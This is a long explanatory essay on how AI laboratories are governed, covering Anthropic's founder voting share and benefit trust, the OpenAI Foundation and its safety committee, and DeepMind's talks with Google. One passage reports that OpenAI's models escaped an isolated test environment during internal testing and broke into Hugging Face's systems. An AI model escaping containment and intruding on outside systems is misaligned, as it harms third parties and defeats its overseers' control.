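If no majority of the founders agrees, the bloc's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the bloc ends once the company that holds the share has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. At least five founders would have to leave before the 90 days began.

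As founders leave, fewer people are needed to control the 50.1% share. When five members remain, three make a majority. When three remain, two are enough, and they could outvote every other shareholder. The ending rule prevents the last founder from holding the whole share alone, but it allows two founders to come very close to that.

The seven can also name confidential, ranked successors, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026). Outsiders therefore don't know who might later get a say. Lichtenberg states the rule for ending the share in terms of the seven founders themselves, but if successors counted towards the minimum of three, the share could outlast the founders' careers.

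Ben Mann, whom Anthropic calls a co-founder, is not a member of the founders' company and will have no part in deciding its votes, according to a footnote in the prospectus. He helped develop GPT-3 at OpenAI, has been at Anthropic since its founding in January 2021, and co-leads its experimental products team. Anthropic called him a co-founder in an announcement less than two weeks before it filed the prospectus. A spokesperson said the title was still fair and that his role had not changed.

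Each member owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% and still help decide how to vote the Class F share.

Rijo found two more voting arrangements among the exhibits. Two charities that own Anthropic stock have given Dario Amodei irrevocable proxies to vote their shares. These votes add little while the founders agree, because the founders already have a majority. They could become important if the founders deadlocked, because Class A votes would then decide the outcome, or if the Class F share ceased to exist.

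### What the trust can do

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted more than the legal form of a public benefit corporation, which makes directors accountable only to shareholders and gives them no personal reason to serve the public. Anthropic therefore let people without a financial interest choose most of the directors.

Since February 2026, the trust has had the right to choose four of the seven directors. It can also remove them. The trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board, and serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals. Means described managements in the 1920s that chose their own successors by controlling the proxy committee. Anthropic's trustees can choose their successors openly, under the rules of the trust.

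Four of the five trustee positions were filled at the time of the listing. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds support his view, although a trustee can understand a technical dispute without having trained a model, especially with good advice.

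Anthropic's prospectus expressly denies the trust and its trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to Popular AI. Anthropic published the trust agreement with the prospectus. Four days earlier, Theo Francis had written in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the German version of a Wall Street Journal article, that the trust could fill the board and block important decisions under undisclosed terms.

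The two accounts can be reconciled, because directors and founders can each block a merger or charter change but neither group can force one through alone. loops found that the earlier charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and supposed that the notice was meant to let the trust act through the directors it had chosen. Delaware law also generally requires a board to approve a merger or charter change before shareholders vote on it. Four directors who opposed a merger could therefore stop it before the founders voted, and the founders could vote down a merger that those directors supported.

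### Three disputes

Suppose first that outside shareholders want to replace one of the three directors elected by the general vote, and the founders want to keep that director. The founders have 50.1% of the vote, so they would win even if every other Class A holder voted against them.

The real margin would be wider, because the founders also own Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. This implies roughly 17 billion shares in total, so the founders' 1.7 billion or so are about a tenth of the company. At least a third of all shares are Class N, so the founders' fraction of Class A is larger, probably around 15%. This gives them about seven more percentage points of the general vote, and they would win by something like 57 to 43 even if every outside holder voted against them. Low turnout would strengthen their position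 further. If holders of only 70% of Class A voted, the Class F share alone would have about 59% of the votes cast.

Outside shareholders have a few remedies left, though none lets them choose a director. They can sell their shares, and a falling share price makes it more expensive for the company to raise money or pay staff in stock. A large enough group can sue over how the directors balance profit against the public purpose. Delaware law also gives a class of stock its own vote on some charter changes that would harm that class in particular.

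If the founders split four to three, the four direct the whole 50.1% and the public has no more influence than before. Deadlock is less likely with seven members, but one abstention or departure could produce a three-three split. Three candidates for one seat could also leave nobody with four supporters.

Suppose that Class A votes divide 55 to 45 in favour of a proposal during a deadlock. The 50.1% then divides in the same proportion, adding about 27.6 points for the proposal and 22.5 against. The proposal passes by 55 to 45 overall, so Class A holders, who otherwise have no effect on the result, decide it completely.

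That gives each group of founders a reason to compromise, unless it expects to win a vote of Class A holders. The founders' own shares would count in that vote, as would the charities' shares that Dario Amodei votes, so a founder opposing him in a deadlock would start with fewer votes. But large funds that bought in the offering could, together with earlier shareholders and employees who own Class A stock, easily outvote both sides.

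The hardest dispute would arise if the trust's four directors wanted to replace the chief executive and the other three did not. Boards appoint and dismiss chief executives, so the founders' 50.1% would not count in the decision. If all seven seats were filled and every director voted, the board would dismiss the chief executive by four votes to three.

The chief executive would keep his job if one of the trust's four directors sided with him, and might keep it if one of their seats were empty. In early October 2026, the trust had only three directors on the board, so a vote to dismiss him would have tied. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, which he clearly would in a vote on his own dismissal, so the motion would have failed for lack of a majority. loops thought that the trust should fill the seat without delay, and the risk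 of a tie is a good reason to agree. Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats carries an additional approval requirement, so the trustees may not be able to fill it on their own.

The founders couldn't vote out the four directors for dismissing the chief executive, because only the trust can remove those directors. The founders could keep their three seats and might even keep the dismissed chief executive on the board, where his successor would have to work with him. They could also try to change the trust.

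### Was the trust powerless?

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, described three ways to amend it. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a supermajority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

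The lawyers called the last of these "a kind of failsafe" because the trustees choose their own successors, and somebody else needed a way to stop them if they started to make terrible decisions. The required supermajority would grow over time, because Anthropic would have more experience of the arrangement and because more powerful technology would call for a firmer commitment. The lawyers also described the trust as a modest experiment, which suggests they thought some of the details might prove wrong.

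*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that nobody could assess the failsafe clause without knowing how large the supermajority had to be. If a few large investors could reach it together, the trust would keep its powers only as long as those investors allowed it. At the time, Amazon and Google were both large investors, and the trust could not yet elect a majority of the board.

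The post also raised a second clause from the lawyers' account, which allowed the company, and groups of shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough, to enforce the trust. A trust set up for a purpose may have no individual beneficiaries who could sue the trustees, so its founding agreement has to give that job to someone. Enforcing the trust lets shareholders hold the trustees to the existing rules, whereas amending it lets them change those rules, including the one that gives the trust its board seats.

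The lawyers had thus given their main answer about seven months before the charge. It was a reasonable defence of having an override, but it did not say how many shareholders had to agree to use it. A failsafe that requires nearly every shareholder to agree is very different from one that requires only three. Whatever the figure was, keeping it secret also made the trust weaker as a public commitment, because outsiders couldn't tell what Anthropic had committed itself to.

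By October 2026, the charter alone gave shareholders no way to override the trust. loops read it and found one provision for converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares, which required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of stock. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement. loops also noticed references to a separate voting agreement that the trust had apparently signed, and worried that it might require the trust to choose certain directors.

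Rijo's list of the documents that Anthropic filed later that month includes the trust agreement, an agreement among the founders and a stockholders' agreement. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. So the override exists, and the critics were right that the trust's power depends on other people's consent. They had mostly worried about outside investors, but Amazon and Google currently hold stock without a general vote. All the other outside shareholders together have less than half of that vote, so no supermajority is possible without the founders.

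The founders can't easily reach a supermajority alone either. If the threshold were two-thirds of the general vote, for instance, they would need about 16.6 points beyond the Class F share, or a third of all Class A votes. At 75% they would need half of the Class A votes, and at 85% about 70%. These thresholds are only illustrative. The founders' own Class A shares would supply some of the votes, but fewer as they give stock away. With a separate employee vote, they also have to persuade employees as well as investors.

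How much the employees protect the trust depends on what the dispute is about. If the trust's directors wanted to delay a profitable model because of a safety concern that most of the staff thought was exaggerated, employees who own Anthropic stock would have a financial reason to side with the founders, in addition to their honest disagreement. If many of the staff shared the concern, the founders would probably fail. The trust is therefore most exposed when both the founders and the staff oppose it.

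One of the lawyers' three routes seems to have closed. The trustees and directors could amend the trust together only until it gained the power to elect a majority of the board, which happened in February 2026. This removes the risk that a friendly board and compliant trustees quietly rewrite the agreement without asking shareholders.

The trust's public record so far consists mainly of choosing directors, such as Narasimhan in April 2026. This shows that the trust can fill seats, but it is weak evidence about whether the trustees would remove a director, or support a board that dismissed a founder, over the founders' objections.

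### Large stakes without votes

Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding stock after the offering and the private sale, and Google owned 13.4%, according to Zinner's reading of the final prospectus. These figures exclude the 147 million extra shares the underwriters bought, which would lower each by about 0.1 percentage points. Each stake was worth roughly $200 billion at the offer price.

| Holder | Approximate share of the stock | Share of the general vote | Directors it can elect alone |
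|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | None | 0 |
| Google | 13.4% | None | 0 |
| Seven founders, if united | 10% | 50.1%, plus their Class A votes | 3 |
| Buyers in the public offering | 6–7% | About 5% | 0 |
| The trust | None | None | 4 |

Rijo reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. That figure and the 14.6% could both be correct if they are percentages of different totals. The 14.6% is a share of the outstanding stock, but companies often also count shares they have promised but not yet issued, such as those due under employees' options. Amazon's holding would be 12% of a total about 22% larger than the outstanding stock. Alternatively, the cap may limit what Amazon can acquire under a particular financing agreement without requiring it to sell shares it obtained in other ways. Some of its stake came from notes that converted into shares when Anthropic listed.

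Amazon's stock carries no general vote, so the distinction matters much less than it otherwise would. A change from 12% to 14.6% raises Amazon's claim on the profits by more than a fifth but gives it no more say in general votes. A cap on a non-voting stake mainly limits how much of the company's value one supplier can own and how much trouble the supplier could cause by selling its whole stake at once.

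Amazon and Google still have influence in other ways. They supply compute under contracts with their own terms, and conditions in financing agreements determine when some of the money arrives. Zinner adds that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

### Other companies with unequal votes

Many companies have more than one class of stock, though Anthropic is an extreme case. Lichtenberg reports data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class. So did 41% of all companies that went public that year, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

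Ritter also found that, since 1980, technology companies that listed with two or more classes of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. This is some evidence against the view that founders with secure voting control usually waste their shareholders' money, but it doesn't show that unequal votes cause higher returns.

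Founders of unusually promising companies can more easily demand extra votes, so those companies might have done just as well with one class of shares.

In the usual arrangement, founders hold shares with ten or more votes each and elect the entire board, though their power often declines as they sell. Anthropic's founders keep a fixed percentage of the votes after almost any sale or gift of shares, but they can fill fewer than half of the board seats. The New York Times Company is a closer comparison in one respect, because a class of stock held largely by a family trust elects most of its directors. Its ordinary shareholders elect the rest, whereas the founders' votes are enough to decide the remaining seats at Anthropic.

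### Researchers who hold the votes

Five of the seven founders are known mainly for research. Kaplan and McCandlish led the 2020 work on scaling laws, which describe how a language model improves with more data and compute. Brown was first author on the GPT-3 paper, Olah made his reputation studying what happens inside neural networks, and Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI. Clark worked on policy and Daniela Amodei on operations. If the five researchers agreed, they could direct the Class F share without the other two.

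Some of this fits the managerialists' prediction well. Investors competed to fund a company whose work they could not easily judge, and accepted very weak voting rights in return. Galbraith thought experts would be safe from shareholders only while a company could pay for its own growth. Anthropic's founders have protected themselves in another way, by raising the money from stockholders who can't outvote them.

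Burnham's critics could reply that the founders are secure because they hold the votes, and that their expertise only helped them get good terms. Mann's case supports this reply, since he had much the same background as several of the seven and was there from the start, but has no say over the controlling share. Neither does any researcher who joined later, however good. To these researchers, the founders are controlling shareholders with the same power to refuse as any other.

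Means would probably have counted the Class F share as a legal device for control, like the voting stock that let Dillon Read control Dodge Brothers cheaply. After giving away 80% of their equity, the founders would own about 2% of Anthropic and still have a majority of the general vote. But Means also placed control with whoever could choose most of the board, and by that test the trust controls Anthropic. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run the company indefinitely, with the trust taking over only once enough of them have left. He may well be right about what happens in practice, because the trustees depend on people inside the company for much of what they know about its models. Aghion and Tirole's model would also predict that the trust's directors approve most of what the founders propose.

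The pledges fit poorly with Burnham's view that people who control access eventually take a larger share of the income. The founders have promised to keep control while giving away most of the income. They haven't yet fully met those pledges, and keeping even a fifth of their current holdings would leave each of them with about $4 billion at the offer price. But if they follow through, wealth will be a poor guide to who runs Anthropic.

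The structure doesn't require the founders to use their power for safety. It protects them from shareholders who want faster profits, and would protect them equally well if they wanted faster profits themselves. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita and Frazier (2026) discuss the related question of what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. At Anthropic, the trust's four directors are the main formal check on the founders if they change their minds about safety.

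A founder's expertise can also go out of date without affecting the votes. Someone who understood language models better than almost anyone in 2020 might spend the next fifteen years managing people and meeting governments, while younger researchers came to understand the current models far better. The Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the general vote, and the younger researchers would hold Class E.

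## A charity in control: OpenAI's board and foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, owns about a quarter of OpenAI's for-profit company, OpenAI Group, and appoints its whole board. Microsoft owned slightly more of the company when the current structure began in October 2025, but it can't appoint any directors. On paper, the Foundation is more powerful than Anthropic's trust, which fills four of seven board seats.

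The Foundation has this power because it holds OpenAI's Class N stock, and only the holder of that stock can appoint directors. If OpenAI sells new shares to investors, the Foundation's claim on the profits shrinks, but its power to appoint stays the same. (Anthropic uses the name Class N for nearly the opposite, its stock with no general vote.)

### From capped profits to ordinary shares

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for larger-scale research. Investors' returns were capped, and any profit above the cap belonged to the non-profit. The non-profit also managed the subsidiary and reserved the right to govern AGI.

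In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to separate the non-profit from the company. The company would run itself, and the non-profit would pay for charitable work in areas such as health and education, with no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, negotiated with OpenAI over the plan. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the non-profit's board had decided to keep control of the company and take a significant stake in it.

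The table below draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group that campaigned against the original plan.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit's power over the company | Manages it | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
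| Non-profit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a warrant |
| Non-profit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |

The company completed this change, which it called a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI Group became a public benefit corporation, and all its stockholders now share in its profits without a cap.

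The Foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The number of shares increases with the price. The stakes imply that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the time, so the company would have to be worth more than $5 trillion for the warrant to pay out, ignoring any new shares issued in the meantime.

### Who can remove whom

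The Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time. Other shareholders can also remove a director, but they need two-thirds of the vote, and they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

That threshold is hard to reach. If each share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the other shareholders need 66.7 of the remaining 74 points, or about 90% of their shares. They can't reach that without Microsoft. If new share sales reduced the Foundation's stake to 20%, they would need about 83%. Even if they removed a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

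The Foundation's board has eleven members, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. These nine include Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined both boards in July 2026. The other two Foundation directors, the AI researchers Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers.

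The nine shared directors therefore have a large majority on the board that decides whether they keep their company seats, much like the managements that Means studied. However, eight of the nine are not OpenAI employees, and the directors have a legal duty to a charitable mission. *Not For Private Gain* still points out that if most of the directors are loyal to the company first, the Foundation's power to appoint mainly protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

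The overlap also affects who could dismiss Altman. The non-profit's board removed him in November 2023, when a majority vote was enough, but he returned within days. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), which reports an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Elon Musk. With eight such directors, dismissing Altman would take six votes, so three directors could block it.

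The Foundation's board could get around this rule by replacing the company's directors with people willing to dismiss him. If it decides by simple majority, that also takes six votes, but Kolter and Christiano could supply two of them. Four of the shared directors would then be enough, compared with six under the bylaw. This would be a drastic step, and the directors would have to be willing to replace several of their own colleagues.

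### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general did not have to approve the recapitalisation, but either could have gone to court to oppose it. They agreed not to in return for about 20 commitments from OpenAI. The California commitments are in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). The Delaware commitments are very similar, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises them.

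Some of the commitments protect the Foundation's control. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, merge or sell material assets, amend its governance guidelines, issue more Class N stock, or harm the rights attached to that stock. It also needs approval to create other stock with voting rights in director elections, except for some shares used in acquisitions. The Foundation keeps these rights only while it holds the Class N stock, and its board may decide to give that stock up.

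Under another commitment, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues, without the balancing that a public benefit corporation normally requires. Suppose that releasing a model a month early would earn $1 billion but leave the company less time to test whether it helps people build weapons. OpenAI's directors are not supposed to consider the money, whereas Anthropic's directors could weigh it against the risk.

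This rule is stricter than Anthropic's, but it covers less than it might seem to. OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety and security issue, and Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly covering decisions such as lobbying. A breach is also hard to prove, because directors who were thinking about revenue can usually find a mission-related reason for the same decision. They might even sincerely argue that more revenue advances the mission by paying for research.

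The means of enforcement vary.

| Commitment | Who can act on it | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints and removes company directors | Foundation's board | It added Vélez and Vince in July 2026 |
| Foundation approves major changes | Foundation's board | No known use |
| Only the mission counts on safety | Attorneys general, mainly through their power over the charity | Critics question compliance |
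| Committee can delay or stop a release | Safety and Security Committee | Two formal requests for delay |
| 21 days' notice of a change of control, mission or Class N rights | Attorneys general | No known trigger by September 2026 |
| A second director who serves only the Foundation | Attorneys general | Christiano, September 2026 |
| Annual public report on the mission | Attorneys general | None by September 2026 |

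California's attorney general is entitled to notice of a proposed change but cannot veto it. The attorney general has 21 days to examine the change and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but would have to persuade OpenAI to drop the change or go to court to stop it. The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes under the California memorandum, which ends only if both sides agree in writing.

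The attorneys general can also act against the Foundation's directors for neglecting their duties. Not For Private Gain argues that this would cover directors who kept company directors in office while those company directors undermined the mission, or who allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the charity's beneficiaries, who are all of humanity. Members of the public have no rights under the California memorandum, so its enforcement depends mostly on a public official who has many other duties.

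### The committee that can stop a release

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over OpenAI's research. When the board formed the committee in May 2024, it could only make recommendations, and Altman was one of the directors leading it (OpenAI, 2024). An unpublished board resolution from September 2024 set out its current authority.

The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require safeguards and halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The California memorandum also requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. The committee's chair, Kolter, can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as the company's directors.

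Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. He said nobody at the company had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging, but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the delays happened. They could have been short delays that the company's own researchers welcomed. There is no public case of the committee permanently refusing a release or insisting on a delay that Altman opposed.

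An incident in the summer of 2026 showed that controlling releases has a limit. During internal testing, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI did not realise that its models were responsible until about a week after the attack.

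None of this required a release, so a veto over releases could not have prevented it. The committee's remit also includes development, and it might have stopped the tests if it had known what was happening and understood the danger. It is not public whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation, and *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, notes that the California attorney general's office is also investigating.

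Aghion and Tirole's model fits this case well. The committee has formal authority over a test that it may not know about, while the staff running the test make the actual decision. Part-time directors can't follow thousands of experiments, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The memorandum offers a remedy by requiring the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs. If they disagree about how much that is, the Foundation's board decides. The committee's weakness may therefore come more from how the board uses its rights than from the rights themselves.

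Christiano's appointment should help. The OpenAI Foundation announced on 9 September 2026 that he would join its board and the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, later founded the Alignment Research Center and has evaluated frontier models for the US government. He is much better placed than most directors to notice when a reassuring report leaves something out. But he is one person, and the board that presumably decides who sits on the committee still consists mostly of the company's directors.

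### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor, sued in 2024, arguing that its leaders had betrayed the charity and enriched themselves. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

Musk lost in May 2026 without a ruling on the merits of his claims. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. The jury also found that he had waited too long to sue Microsoft for aiding the alleged breach, according to the Daily Journal. The jurors answered only questions about timing, as The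 Decoder (2026) reported from the verdict form, so defence lawyer William Savitt overstated the verdict when he said that they had found Musk's account to be "stories, not facts".

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. He may struggle, because whether he sued in time was a question of fact and the judge thought substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, according to Fortune (2026). The recapitalisation stands unless an appeal succeeds. The case does not settle whether the conversion breached the charity's duties or whether a donor who sued promptly could have stopped it.

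The trial revealed more about how OpenAI works. Kolter described the delays, Schizer analysed the bylaws, and Taylor indicated, when asked, that the non-profit had no staff for AI safety research. He said that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and described the non-profit as a grant-making organisation. This is a reasonable description of who does the daily work. But Taylor, who chairs the non-profit, did not mention that the commitments to the attorneys general also make it responsible for checking that work.

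Trial documents also revealed directors' outside interests. *OpenAI Report Card* cites a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, signed about two months after the California memorandum. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held personal stakes in Cerebras. The report card calls this part of a pattern of self-dealing. The stakes alone don't show that the contract was bad or that the directors handled the conflict improperly. But they matter for another of the commitments, which requires most of the company's directors to be independent. The company's own board decides who qualifies.

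### A listing that has not happened yet

OpenAI has not yet had to show public investors how it would preserve the Foundation's control. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft prospectus in June 2026. In September, Altman said that OpenAI was delaying the listing amid concerns about AI safety, according to Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*.

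EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed its listing to the first half of 2027. It also reports that OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but lowered its target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors showed less interest than it expected.

There is no public prospectus, so the October 2025 terms are still the newest. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not amended the company's charter by September 2026. The main changes since the recapitalisation have been to the boards' membership.

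### Did the need for money weaken the charity?

OpenAI's critics argue that it gave up much of the charity's power to offer investors a stake in an ordinary company. Some of its funding depended on a restructuring, and it could hardly raise money on the present scale while capping investors' returns. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

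The legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter have nearly the opposite worry. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, they argue that guardians who can override investors may harm both the investors and the guardians' own cause, according to Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

The main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights.

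Fried thinks Altman's dismissal failed in a similar way, because Altman returned and the directors most worried about safety left. He also thinks the 2025 agreement constrains the Foundation's directors no more than the old structure did. He prefers Anthropic's trust because a supermajority of investors could end it, which gives the trustees a reason to compromise. He made that comparison in June, before Anthropic's listing left investors unable to form a supermajority without the founders.

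Weissman's criticism is about the current directors, who have seldom visibly opposed the company. Fried concedes that these directors probably won't do anything extreme, but their successors might be less friendly to management. The overlap between the boards makes a clash like Ben & Jerry's less likely for now, but it also makes the Foundation less likely to stop a profitable decision that it ought to stop.

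OpenAI replies that the Foundation still controls the company and has far more money to pursue its mission. The Foundation does control the company in Means's sense, because it chooses the whole board. Weissman's word "illusory" also looks too strong after Kolter's testimony, although two delays of unknown length are modest evidence. But the texts support the critics on how the non-profit's role has changed. It used to manage the business and could put the mission first in any decision. Now it has to rely on its choice of directors for everything except safety and security and the few major changes that need its approval.

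OpenAI's non-profit became much wealthier in 2025. It had about $14 million on hand at the start of the year, and by the end it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. The non-profit awarded only about $41 million in grants that year, but in March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

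It is harder to judge whether the Foundation got a good price for giving up its right to all profit above the caps, because OpenAI has not disclosed the caps in detail. Suppose, for illustration, that investors and employees could have collected $1 trillion before everything else went to the non-profit, leaving aside its old 2% stake and its new warrant.

| Total eventually paid out | Foundation's share under the caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
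|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $0.78 trillion |

In this example, the Foundation does better under the new terms if OpenAI is moderately successful and much worse if it is enormously successful. The warrant would return some of the difference, but its terms are not public either. The Foundation gave up the most in the case the caps were designed for, in which AGI makes a few investors extremely rich.

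The new stake also gives the Foundation a reason to want a higher share price. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant in particular could bias the Safety and Security Committee towards speed. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable stake. The Foundation's directors don't personally receive its money, and the company's directors are not allowed to consider anyone's financial interest on safety matters. Still, a charity that hopes to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on curing diseases could easily persuade itself that a release should go ahead.

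Investors may yet ask for further changes to OpenAI's structure. Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list at a reasonable value, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. OpenAI could not make such a change alone. To reduce the rights of the Class N stock, it would need the Foundation's written approval and would have to give the attorneys general 21 days' notice. It would also need California's consent to end its memorandum. Investors could refuse to buy the shares until all these parties agreed.

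## Laboratories with a controlling owner: Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratories and xAI each belong to a larger company and have no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation. The parent company's chief executive can cut a laboratory's budget, merge its teams, replace its leader or hold back its papers as an ordinary management decision. An outside investor would need a contract granting each of these powers.

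Some of these laboratories have been legally separate companies. DeepMind, for instance, is a British company with its own directors. This protects its researchers very little, because a sole shareholder can replace the directors. The owner's promises to the subsidiary are also hard to enforce, since the subsidiary's directors would have to sue the company that appointed them. Researchers who want a binding promise do better to get it before they sell the laboratory, and to have it made to them personally or to an outside body.

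### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, could still refuse to sell when Google offered to buy the company in 2014. Smith, writing for the news site Sifted, puts the price at $400 million. The founders wanted safeguards. TIME reported in 2024 that Google had promised never to use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes. Google also agreed to set up an ethics board. According to a 2019 article by Hal Hodson in 1843, The Economist's magazine, a secret agreement would give that board control of DeepMind's core technology if the laboratory achieved AGI.

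Google never named the board's members, and there is no public record of the board deciding anything. Because the agreement is secret, it is unclear whether anyone outside Google could enforce it.

The founders then spent years trying to get a stronger arrangement. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the negotiations. According to the Journal, DeepMind's leaders thought that no single company should control such powerful technology, and their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind that non-profit groups use. Alphabet, Google's parent, ended the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

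The founders' position was weak because they were negotiating with their main funder. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its accounts for that year show that Alphabet waived about £1.1 billion DeepMind owed it. An independent DeepMind would have had to find similar funding elsewhere, along with the compute. Its leaders could resign, but they could not take the code, the models or the company's name with them. Suleyman left Google in 2022 and co-founded a rival, Inflection AI, while Hassabis and Legg stayed.

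Even so, Alphabet didn't interfere much with the research in those years. Smith describes DeepMind as having operated largely independently "until recently", with Google's money and hardware and the freedom to choose its own problems. Losing the dispute over legal structure therefore had little effect on the researchers at first, but it mattered more once Google's commercial position changed.

### The merger with Google Brain

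OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 put Google behind in a business it had expected to lead. On 20 April 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that DeepMind would merge with Google Brain, the company's other main AI laboratory. Hassabis would run the combined unit, Google DeepMind, and Brain's Jeff Dean would become Google's chief scientist.

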